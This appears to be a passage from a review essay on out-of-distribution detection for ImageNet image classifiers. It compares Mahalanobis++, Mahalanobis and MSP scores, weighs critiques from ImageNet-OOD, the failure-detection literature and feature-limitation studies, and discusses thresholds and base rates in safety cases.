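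These results support the direction of Müller and Hein's finding, since Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score on 17 of the 21 models, but the average gain was only 1.5 points, compared with 10.9 in the original paper. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the two groups ran the networks. Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% accuracy for the same ViT-B16-augreg checkpoint that reached 84.5% in Müller and Hein's tests, and 84.8% instead of 90.1% for the large EVA02, so their absolute figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In the 2024 study, CLIP networks often had FPRs above 90% with feature-based scores. Janiak and colleagues recorded a plain Mahalanobis FPR of 47.6% on NINCO for a CLIP network fine-tuned only on ImageNet-1K, so that failure does not extend to all CLIP pretraining.

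The benefit of Mahalanobis++ also depends on the scale of the dataset. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on small-image datasets such as CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network, VGG-13, trained in three different ways, and fine-tuned vision transformers. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformers, but it was rarely among the scores statistically tied for best. On ImageNet models it ranked best most often, in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the plain version. Müller and Hein had also seen smaller gains on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet and suggested that the underlying fault is milder at that scale, though Mahalanobis++ still had the lowest average FPR in their CIFAR-100 tests.

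In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained only on ImageNet-1K but with different training recipes. No detector was best throughout. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76%, then declined slightly among more accurate models trained with modern recipes. This agrees with the 2024 finding that accuracy is a poor guide to OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues included the plain and relative Mahalanobis scores but not Mahalanobis++, so they did not test the correction.

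### Whether pretraining reveals the "unknown" classes

One objection to relying on large pretrained networks is that a network trained on ImageNet-21K may already have learned to recognise objects that a test treats as unknown. A low FPR would then partly reflect earlier exposure to those objects. Krumpl and colleagues restricted their study to ImageNet-1K training to avoid this overlap.

Müller and Hein's 2025 results include ten networks tested both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. With Mahalanobis++, their average FPR on NINCO is 33.8% with the pretraining and 52.8% without it. This 19-point difference is larger than the average gain from rescaling. Exposure to broader data may not explain all of it, because the pretrained versions were also more accurate and several used larger images. Even so, the lowest error rates clearly depend on broader training data.

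Mahalanobis++ still outperforms the MSP baseline without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Among the ten versions without it, MSP has an average FPR of 67.0%, about 14 points higher than Mahalanobis++. The simple score therefore helps even when the network has learned only the ID classes, although it still classifies more than half of the NINCO images as in-distribution.

Seeing a class in pretraining also does not guarantee that a detector will reject it as out-of-distribution. In the 2023 paper, a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K identified most of the Galápagos fur seals, but the Mahalanobis detector, using a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted nearly all of them as in-distribution. Fine-tuning on 1,000 classes may weaken distinctions that are not needed to tell those classes apart.

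In their 2024 study, Müller and Hein also applied the Mahalanobis score to ImageNet-21K networks before fine-tuning, when they had been trained on all 21,000 classes without favouring the 1,000 ID classes. Every network did worse on NINCO than it did after fine-tuning, so training on the extra classes was not enough on its own. But the best network before fine-tuning had an FPR of about 40%, lower than any detector in the study achieved on networks that were trained only on ImageNet-1K or started from CLIP.

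How much the objection matters depends on the use. If a food classifier has no donut class, its operator benefits when pretraining has taught the network what donuts look like, and the test result is a fair guide to how well the detector will work. For objects that appear in no training collection, such as a newly discovered species, these networks' NINCO error rates are probably too low.

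## The case against: what these detectors measure and whether it shows safety

Müller measures how well detectors reject photographs of unfamiliar objects. His critics question whether detectors respond to the objects themselves, whether unfamiliar objects are the main danger, and whether a classifier's features contain enough information to detect them.

### Differences between image sources

An image can differ from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift introduces new classes, such as a donut shown to a classifier with no donut class. A covariate shift changes the appearance of known classes, such as drawings of dogs instead of photographs. If a test of new classes also contains covariate shift, a detector can score well by reacting to style or framing.

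In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) accept that older test sets contain many ID objects but argue that clean labels are not enough. They think NINCO may contain hidden covariate shifts that detectors can exploit, because its images come from outside ImageNet and it has few classes.

Their own test set comes from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K. They removed every ImageNet-1K class and every class above or below one in WordNet. They also removed the classes under "organism", where WordNet's links are unreliable (it does not connect "herbivore" to cattle, for example). They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand, leaving out pairs that people cannot easily tell apart, such as violin and viola. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images. The result, also called ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

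Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set from outside ImageNet.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Highest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |
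| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |

ASH-B, which simplifies the features before computing logits, beat MSP by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where the best detector beat MSP by only 0.009.

Two further experiments suggest that newer detectors respond strongly to appearance. In the first, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier remained 98% confident in the correct answer. ViM scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62%. For MSP, the figure after zooming was still 95%. In the second, they applied detectors to untrained networks. No image is familiar to such a network, so a sound detector should do no better than guessing. The detectors consistently scored blurred photographs as OOD and noisy ones as ID, while their results on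 ImageNet-OOD were close to chance.

None of these experiments used NINCO, so the criticism of that set has not been tested directly. OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also contain different classes, which may explain part of the drop between them. Rozumnyi and colleagues' later results give the objection some support, because detectors that did well on NINCO did much worse on mislabelled images from ImageNet. But those images may be unusually difficult for other reasons.

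The best reply, which is not Müller's own, is that all 13 networks were trained on ImageNet-1K alone, whereas Müller's strongest results come from networks pretrained on larger datasets. The studies broadly agree where they overlap. Müller and Hein also found high error rates on an ordinary ResNet-50, even with Mahalanobis++.

ImageNet-OOD cannot easily settle the question for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, because those networks have usually trained on its images with the correct labels. NINCO's many iNaturalist pictures largely avoid that problem but introduce the difference in sources that Yang and colleagues criticise. A fairer test would need new photographs of classes missing from both collections, gathered in the way ImageNet's were.

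### Catching mistakes instead of new classes

Papers on OOD detection often begin by warning that classifiers can fail without notice. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the usual tests measure new-class detection, which means flagging objects from unknown classes, and not failure detection, which means flagging any input the model is likely to get wrong. If a model mistakes a bagel for a pretzel, a failure detector should flag the image, but the usual tests give a detector credit for accepting it because bagels are an ID class.

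Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, likewise propose that detectors should flag whatever the deployed model cannot predict correctly, whether the cause is a new class or a change in appearance. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, add that "OOD" has no clear boundary once appearance changes. As they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The network's mistakes can be identified from the labels at every step, even though nobody can say at which step the photographs become OOD.

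Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. They tested it with two networks on new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. Across the 18 new-class tests, the detector missed a median of more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on ID images.

That share depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier with 93.7% accuracy receives 10,000 ID images and 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 1,000 new-class images, the same detector catches 1,000 of 1,630 errors, or 61%.

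Which of two imperfect detectors is better can also depend on the goal. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 ID images and 100 images of new classes, and labels 800 of the ID images correctly. Both detectors accept 950 of the ID images.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| New-class images accepted, of 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Misclassified ID images accepted, of 200 | 160 | 190 |
| Total wrong answers accepted | 200 | 220 |
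| Correct answers rejected, of 800 | 10 | 40 |

Detector B is better at detecting new classes, with an FPR of 30% compared with 40% for detector A, but A is better at detecting failures because it accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects fewer correct ones. If new classes are common, B becomes the better failure detector. With 1,000 new-class images and the same rates, A would accept 560 wrong answers and B 490.

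Yang and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real detectors. With ImageNet-OOD as the new classes, the highest logit was slightly better than MSP at new-class detection but worse at failure detection, with an AUROC of 0.841 compared with 0.869. It was no better than MSP at separating new classes from correctly classified ID images (0.863 compared with 0.869). Its advantage at new-class detection came from giving higher scores to misclassified ID images, which it separated better from the new classes (0.618 compared with 0.547).

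Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score more broadly, using a ViT pretrained on ImageNet. They measured the error rate among accepted images and averaged it over all thresholds, so lower values are better. The table shows their results with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
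| Unseen members of known groups | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

For the third row, they trained the network to recognise broad groups of classes and kept one class in each group for testing, so it might learn "trees" without seeing a willow. The network could still assign the unseen class to the correct group, but the average error rate with the Mahalanobis score was more than twice as high as with MSP. The Mahalanobis score did better than MSP on the new classes from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but not on house numbers. On photographs from wildlife cameras, it did worse than MSP even when the animals were from new classes, at 0.360 compared with 0.267.

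These tests predate Mahalanobis++, but later work suggests that rescaling does not remove the problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier included the corrected score among their 22 detectors. Scores based on class probabilities were still best at detecting misclassified images, on both convolutional networks and vision transformers, while other kinds of score were best at detecting new classes. They also cite a medical imaging benchmark in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure, but another in which feature-based scores did better at OOD detection.

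Other recent papers also distinguish the two goals. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did worse at failure detection. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines the task as accepting only correct predictions on known classes, and warns that changes in appearance make known and unknown classes harder to separate. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), evaluations still mostly treat ID and OOD images separately, although a real system receives both.

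The best available reply, which Müller has not made, is that a classifier has no correct label for a NINCO image, so every NINCO image that a detector accepts leads to a wrong answer. Guérin and colleagues agree that rejecting new-class images never discards a correct prediction. A lower FPR on NINCO therefore reduces one kind of failure, provided the detector does not accept more misclassified ID images. New-class detection also has uses apart from safety, such as finding unfamiliar objects for which a developer should collect training data.

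An operator could use MSP to catch confusion among known classes and Mahalanobis++ to catch inputs from new classes. But each check also rejects some correct answers, so the combination would need its own test on both kinds of error. The objection still matters for Müller's work because his stated aim is a system that flags any input it cannot process properly, and NINCO measures only part of that ability.

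### Features learned only from known classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better test sets and scores cannot solve the underlying problem. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and scores such as MSP measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither kind of score measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

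They illustrate this with a small network trained to recognise cats, airplanes and trucks, which reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Training had never required the network to tell the two animals apart, since whatever distinguishes a cat from a truck also fits a dog. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

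To see whether larger networks have the same problem, Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID and OOD images. Even with OOD examples, which a real detector doesn't have, the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as a limit for every feature-based method. This is slightly too strong, because the oracle's boundary through the feature space must be flat, while distance scores such as Mahalanobis can produce curved ones.

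Their next experiment shows that the features often contain useful information that the Mahalanobis score does not use. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, then kept only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the ViTs, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

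A user without OOD examples cannot choose directions this way, and the best directions for one OOD dataset do not suit another. Directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made a ViT worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist images. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which try to discount irrelevant variation using only ID data, improved ViTs little or not at all on ImageNet-OOD. Mahalanobis++ also needs only ID data and may recover some of the loss by removing differences in feature vector length, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

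Müller and Hein attributed the Mahalanobis score's failures to features that do not fit the assumed Gaussian distributions. A result from Li and colleagues complicates this explanation. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, the Gaussian model fitted the ID images steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD images steadily better. A close fit to the ID features is therefore not enough to make a good detector.

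Some of their evidence against logit-based scores is weaker. They report that these scores do no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures because the classifier is too confident about them. But many of those pictures show zebras, which the 2023 audit counted as ID objects, so the classifier's confidence may be justified.

Li and colleagues also tested whether scale removes the problem. They compared 12 models, the largest of which was trained on 142 million images with DINOv2, a method that needs no labels. Even for that model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But none of the 12 combined pretraining on ImageNet-21K with fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the recipe Müller and Hein recommend.

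Li and colleagues include networks of that kind only in a separate comparison of 54 models, which they scored with MSP. In that comparison, pretraining on ImageNet-21K sharply raised AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but changed accuracy little. They attribute the rise to the OOD images being in the pretraining data. They accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps detection but don't think it is enough.

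These results suggest a reply, though again Müller has not made it. The objection applies most directly to a classifier trained only on its ID classes, but the networks he favours have also learned from thousands of other classes. A network that learned to tell dogs from cats in pretraining may keep the features that separate them, even if its final task includes only cats. It may also lose them in fine-tuning, as perhaps happened with the Galápagos fur seals. Li and colleagues' argument therefore narrows the conditions under which Müller's detectors should work, but it does not show that they fail under the conditions he recommends.

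### What an average error rate leaves out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An average FPR can contribute to one, but it depends on a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. An operator has to choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missing an OOD input against the harm of rejecting a good one. Jaeger and colleagues note that research often neglects this choice. Guérin and colleagues left it out of their study and gave most detectors the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator could not know in advance.

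A threshold that suits one set of images may not suit another. In one test, Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images. MSP then rejected 18% of the correctly classified ImageNet photographs, but 42% of the correctly classified images in ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as paintings, toys and other renditions. The figures for the Mahalanobis score were 59% and 80%.

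The FPR also doesn't show how often OOD inputs occur. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID images and 20% of OOD images, so its FPR is 20%. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it rejects 80 of the 100 OOD images but also 495 ID images, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. Staff who review the alarms may start to ignore them. If 20% of the inputs are OOD, 80% of the alarms are correct with the same FPR, but the detector accepts 400 OOD images, which make up 5% of the images it accepts.

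A false positive rate measured on ordinary photographs also does not cover inputs that someone has deliberately altered to evade the detector. The 2024 survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* treats such inputs as a separate problem.
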